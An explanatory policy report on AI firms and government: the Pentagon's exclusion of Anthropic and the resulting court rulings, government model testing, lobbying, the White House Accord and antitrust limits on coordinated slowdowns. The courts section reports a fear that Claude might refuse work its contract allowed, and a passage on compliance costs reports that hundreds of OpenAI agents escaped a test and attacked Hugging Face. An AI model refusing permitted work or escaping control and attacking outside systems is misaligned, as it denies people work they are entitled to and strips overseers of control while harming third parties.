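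In July 2026, OpenAI said its defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it rejected from Anthropic, though the contracts may still differ over who decides whether a use breaks the limit. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the Pentagon's business from Anthropic.

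OpenAI and xAI took over most of the classified work from Anthropic. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of it had moved and that he expected the rest to follow within the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven, a military intelligence system built by the data company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he was in charge of the change and would be expected to defend it. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whichever company made it, which is a good reason to hire more suppliers but not to exclude Anthropic.

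### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The law in her case allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one, and held that the law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She also wrote that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

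The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary, so the majority could reach a different result from Lin without rejecting her reading of the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that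 the company would also make Claude refuse work the contract allowed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly is not a risk of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is strong because every supplier limits its product in some way, and a limit that the buyer has read in the contract is very different from a hidden fault. The majority's best answer is that a buyer can't inspect a model's training as it can a contract, so it can't be sure that the model will refuse only what the contract excludes.

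On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, 17 former national security officials argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before signing the formal finding (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant a rehearing because they have overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The judges had not announced a decision by late November.

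For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Other agencies can use Claude, and those contractors can use it for other customers.

### What the dispute meant for the cloud companies

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went much further than the formal designation. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft have defence contracts. If they had obeyed him literally, they would have stopped renting machines to Anthropic and ended the resales that bring in nearly half of its revenue. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Its defence award was capped at $200 million, only 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so the main threat was the loss of its suppliers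 and resellers.

The three companies would also have lost a great deal, including the computing contracts with Anthropic that make up much of their future business. Their interests in the narrower designation differ. The table covers a case in which the Pentagon stops spending $100 on Claude through Amazon and buys another model directly from its maker. It uses the same assumed margin and fee as before, each company's current stakes, and Microsoft's reported 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. It leaves out income from renting out machines.

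| Company | Pentagon switches to ChatGPT | Pentagon switches to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Loses $24.80 | Loses $27.30 |
| Google | Loses $6.70 | Gains $43.30 |
| Microsoft | Gains up to $32 | Almost no change |

Google gains if Gemini gets the work, and Microsoft gains if ChatGPT does. Amazon loses either way, because its 5% of OpenAI is worth much less to it than its fees from Anthropic and its shares in the company. As contractors, these companies also had to help carry out the ban by keeping Claude out of their defence work. A Pentagon official who asked Microsoft how hard it would be to replace Claude in a system would be asking a company that stood to gain from the replacement.

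There is no evidence that any of these companies encouraged the ban. The public record suggests that they opposed it, at least in its broad version. Four trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. One of them was CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in a personal capacity. A technology company has reason to fear a precedent that lets the government cut off a supplier over a contract dispute, even if it profits from this dispute.

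Amazon continues to sell Claude to the government. On 1 December 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding security flaws, available to approved public-sector teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for American government customers, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by American arms-export rules. Amazon therefore has to offer the model to some officials while keeping it out of its work for others.

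### Governments that test the models they buy

In August 2024, the institute that became CAISI signed the US government's first agreements to test models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with developers. The two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings a few weeks after each model's release. The agreements are voluntary, and neither institute can stop a release.

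Britain's February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers both work with the institute, which tests AI models, and the possible use of Claude in public services. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is similar. Neither commits the government to buy anything, but a minister who has announced a partnership with a company would find it awkward if the institute then published a damning report on that company's model.

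In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) both tests and uses AI models. It runs voluntary tests under an executive order of June 2026, and Judge Lin cites news reports that it had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos by then. An agency that already depends on a model may hesitate to report a fault that would force it to stop using the model. It may also test that model better than any other, because its staff know it best.

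The organisational conflict rules don't help here because they bind contractors, not the government, but other rules cover the purchase. For contracts under the FAR, an agency has to judge bids by the criteria it announced, and a losing bidder can complain to the GAO. The GAO can do much less about "other transaction" agreements and mainly checks whether the agency was entitled to use one. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to treat suppliers alike and to assess conflicts of interest in writing before they invite bids.

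These rules don't require CAISI to examine every company's model equally hard, or specify which officials may see an unpublished result. Suppose CAISI finds a serious flaw in one developer's model and tells the Pentagon, but has never looked for that flaw in competitors' models. The Pentagon might then switch to a model with the same flaw. A developer that expects this will give the testers as little access as it can. Keeping the results from buyers would restore the developer's trust but leave the Pentagon using a model that another part of the government knew to be unsafe. Running the same tests on every supplier's model and giving buyers all the results would avoid both problems, but developers would have to agree to it or Congress would have to require it.

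CAISI has also had a reason to favour American suppliers since the Commerce Department told it to represent American interests. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several American ones, and found DeepSeek's worse on performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the result to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right. Other researchers can check it because CAISI described its methods, but they can't check the tests it runs privately for American companies that supply the US government.

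## Lobbying and agreements between rivals on safety

Companies that sell AI to governments also try to influence the laws those governments make. They pay lobbyists and fund election campaigns, their executives advise officials, and they make voluntary promises that legislators later turn into law. Some of these promises require competitors to work together on safety, and an agreement between competitors can break competition law even when its purpose is good.

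### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The AI developers started lobbying late. In the third quarter of 2023 Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000, while Meta spent $5.1 million and Amazon $4.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the figures below, the half-year amounts come from Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, and the third-quarter amounts and Nvidia's 2025 total come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The 2025 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are estimates based on reported growth.

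| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly $1.3m in the first half | $3.53m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | Roughly $1.2m in the first half | $2.22m | $1.53m |
| Nvidia | About $6m in the year | – | $2.15m |

Infobae also gives Nvidia's total for the first nine months of 2026 as $6.04 million. That would mean about $2.5 million in the first quarter, which can't be right if the third quarter was a record. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter spending at $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which make the companies hard to compare but don't obviously explain why the group's total is higher than the sum of the filings.

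These companies spend little on lobbying for their size. Anthropic spent $5.64 million in nine months, less than 2 cents for every $100 of revenue. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

Campaign money is a larger expense. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws, had raised more than $100 million by November 2025, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its donors included the venture fund Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Meta launched two committees of its own and pledged "tens of millions" to one. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, which requires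 developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic also disagrees with Nvidia about selling chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Amodei has argued publicly for tighter controls, and Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia invested $10 billion in Anthropic while Congress was debating that ban, but the investment evidently hasn't ended the disagreement.

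The companies agree more about who should make the rules. Most of them want one federal standard to replace at least some state laws, but so far they have mostly failed to get it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. But on 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trade group CCIA had argued that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, an estimate based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

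### Advisers who see the draft first

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services to a board on AI safety. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees in January 2025. Other committees continue. NIST was seeking members for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

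A 1972 law requires most federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to meet in public. Private consultation has no such rules and may give companies more influence. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit new models voluntarily for government review before release. On 27 July the news site The Information reported that the White House had shared its draft standards with the frontier developers and was receiving their comments. The public had seen no draft by the end of July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

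The administration was also considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and help to govern. Such a body would give the industry a permanent share of control rather than an advisory role.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms. Each company promised to:

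- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't break into computer systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

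These terms set no deadline or penalty, and they don't oblige a company to publish what its auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but both had promised this more than two weeks before the signing. The accord's main effect may come later, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

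Earlier promises have become law. Developers began publishing their own safety plans in 2023, and California has required large developers to do so since January 2026. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois's audits in 2028. Legislators tend to copy existing forms, so the first companies to make a promise gain some influence over the law. A law that requires a company to follow its own plan also lets the company decide how demanding the plan is.

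Anthropic endorsed the California law on safety plans in September 2025. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By late 2026 both companies wanted binding national rules, and Anthropic had drafted a bill. OpenAI said it supported the federal framework proposed by Trahan and Jay Obernolte and was open to a Senate proposal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

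Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft bill borrows language from California's recent laws but would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic would thus accept much of what California requires while limiting the power of other states to require more. A national company has a fair reason to want one set of forms instead of fifty, but a company that expected the next state law to be stricter would also want this.

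### The capture argument

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture, blocking regulation and asking for regulation that small rivals can't afford. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' lobbying was partly about "deterring regulation". In September 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking new rules together with an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with the companies he criticises, made a similar complaint, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

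The second accusation depends on fixed costs. If audits, reports and safety staff cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on them, at its third-quarter rate of sales, and a company with $500 million of revenue would spend 4%.

But most of the proposed rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's draft would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Such rules would be hardest on the next company to approach the frontier, which might have spent billions on training and still have few customers.

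Anthropic's draft bill would also serve the company's interests in a different way. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public, and lifted the controls at the end of the month. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The clause would protect Anthropic more from the government than from its competitors, which would get the same protection.

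The companies reply that the risk justifies the cost. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on compliance, the $200 million total would be worthwhile provided it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small. The case for the spending rests on incidents such as the one in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. That incident showed that a developer can lose control of its models, but it caused far less than $100 billion of damage.

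For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, none at all, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, which is closer to the first of the two accusations than to the second. But these interviews record what experts believe and can't show how often lobbying changed a law.

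Companies' behaviour near a legal threshold would provide better evidence. If many developers kept their training runs just under 10^26 calculations, that would show the rules are expensive enough to discourage growth. The companies' private comments on drafts would also help. A company worried about risk should ask for tests that find dangerous behaviour even when its own models might fail them, whereas one seeking protection from rivals would ask for costly procedures that it already follows. Outsiders can make this comparison for NIST's guidance, but not for the standards that the White House shared privately in July.

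### Sharing findings and agreeing to slow down

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways rivals can cooperate on safety: joint testing, accident reports, shared computing power, common standards and, at the extreme, an agreed pause when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. American competition law treats joint testing very differently from an agreed pause.

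Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to develop models more slowly could count as a limit on output. A joint safety project in which each company sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend.

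The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement between rivals to slow AI development would rest on nearly the same claim.

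An example shows why developers might want such an agreement and why it raises antitrust concerns. Suppose two developers could each delay a model by three months for more tests. A developer that delays alone loses $4 billion, of which its rival gains $3 billion. If both delay, each loses $1 billion. Each values the reduction in risk from its own delay at $2 billion. Neither will delay alone, because it would lose $4 billion to gain $2 billion, but both would gain from agreeing to delay. If the $2 billion were instead extra profit from selling an old model for longer, the agreement would be a cartel, but the figures and the customers' three-month wait for a better product would be the same.

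### The forum, the letter and the essay

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Axios reported at the time that the group did not plan to lobby. It runs a fund for safety research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about risks. Felstead found few public details about how the sharing works.

Information about risks is fairly safe to share, but some cooperation between the same companies also protects their sales. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that case but said his staff monitored such cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

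Cooperation can also shut out competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a group of companies access to a powerful model so that they can find security flaws in important software. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports a legal argument that this exclusive access could break the Sherman Act. The security reason for restricting access is plausible, but companies that can't join have to compete without the model.

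In July 2026 senior employees of several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. US law generally lets competitors ask the government together for a rule, even one that would reduce competition, but this permission does not cover an agreement among them to act as if the rule already existed.

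Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, came closer to that line. It proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model able to break into computer systems on its own might have to pass certain tests before its developer could train it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training.
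3. Governments would extend the limits to other countries.

The first step needs no agreement between rivals, and Anthropic took it alone. Amodei acknowledged that the second step raised antitrust problems and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly voiced agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but claim that the four agreed to do so together and that subscribers would get less for their money.

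The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. A company can praise a proposal without accepting it, and it may legally copy a competitor's decision as long as it decides alone. But public statements can still lead to legal action. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its only competitor to end a price war, even though the competitor never accepted.

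### Rivals that own parts of one another

A stake in a rival slightly reduces the cost of a slowdown to the investor. In the example above, suppose Google delays its model and Anthropic gains the $3 billion. If that gain is all profit, Google recovers about $0.4 billion through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic. Its loss falls from $4 billion to $3.6 billion, still more than the $2 billion it gains from lower risk, so the stake wouldn't lead Google to slow down unilaterally. It would help hold an agreement together, because Google would lose about $0.4 billion through its shares if it broke the agreement and took $3 billion of sales from Anthropic.

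The companies' supply contracts discourage an agreement to slow down. If developers limited the computing power they used for training, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips. Amazon and Google are better protected in the short run, because Anthropic must pay them agreed minimums however much computing power it uses. Anthropic would have to find another use for the machines, perhaps by serving more customers, or pay for them to stand idle. Investigators of a slowdown would want to know whether developers decided on it separately or discussed it with investors they shared.

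### Whom a slowdown would protect

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Statements by supporters of a slowdown give critics some support. The July statement described competitive pressure as the obstacle to slowing down, and cartels reduce competitive pressure. Amodei also presented pacing as a way to slow down without giving up America's lead over China, so the plan included keeping a lead from the start.

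Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on which companies have to take part. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both stop for three months, the gap is still six months and the leader keeps its customers. If only the leader stops, the gap shrinks to three months. Limits that apply only once a model reaches a certain ability would therefore help companies that are behind, at least until they reach the same limit. A cap on everyone's computing power would tend to keep the leaders ahead.

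The timing of Anthropic's request is evidence against pure opportunism. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation, when it was much smaller than it is now and had less of a lead to protect. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver, but in the same quarter OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for sharing information. It may simply want legal certainty for something it already believes is lawful.

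### Four ways to allow cooperation

| Route | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Explain which kinds of cooperation the agencies would not challenge | Customers and states could still sue |
| Advance clearance | Let companies describe a plan and learn whether the agencies would object | Covers only the plan described, and customers could still sue |
| Exemption by law | Protect certain kinds of cooperation from antitrust claims | Congress would find it hard to correct a badly drawn exemption |
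| Government-led coordination | Have the government set limits, or supervise an agreement on them | Needs expertise and, for binding limits, usually a new law |

Guidance on AI safety could follow a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that companies can generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this approach suits reports of incidents and flaws in models, but doesn't settle whether companies may discuss release dates or the pace of development. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the agencies' broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

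Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December. The Banks and Schiff proposal does not list agreements to slow down, so it would not cover the second step in Amodei's essay.

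Existing law on joint research gives companies some protection from antitrust claims, but an agreement to do less research hardly qualifies as joint research. Government-led coordination could protect a slowdown from those claims. If Congress limited training directly, the companies would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic.

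The president's signature on the White House Accord does not offer the same protection. In a 1940 case, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The signatories can discuss test methods at their regular meetings with little legal risk, but they should not discuss release dates.

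Federal officials have been sceptical of an exemption and more open to guidance. Ferguson said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said he worried more about chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the government was considering an update to the 2014 statement. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

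*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than the "narrow waiver" Amodei had described three weeks earlier. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Some suggested that the Justice Department review specific plans in advance. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't attribute the answers to named experts, but their views go against what some of the largest AI companies had asked for. One expert pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.
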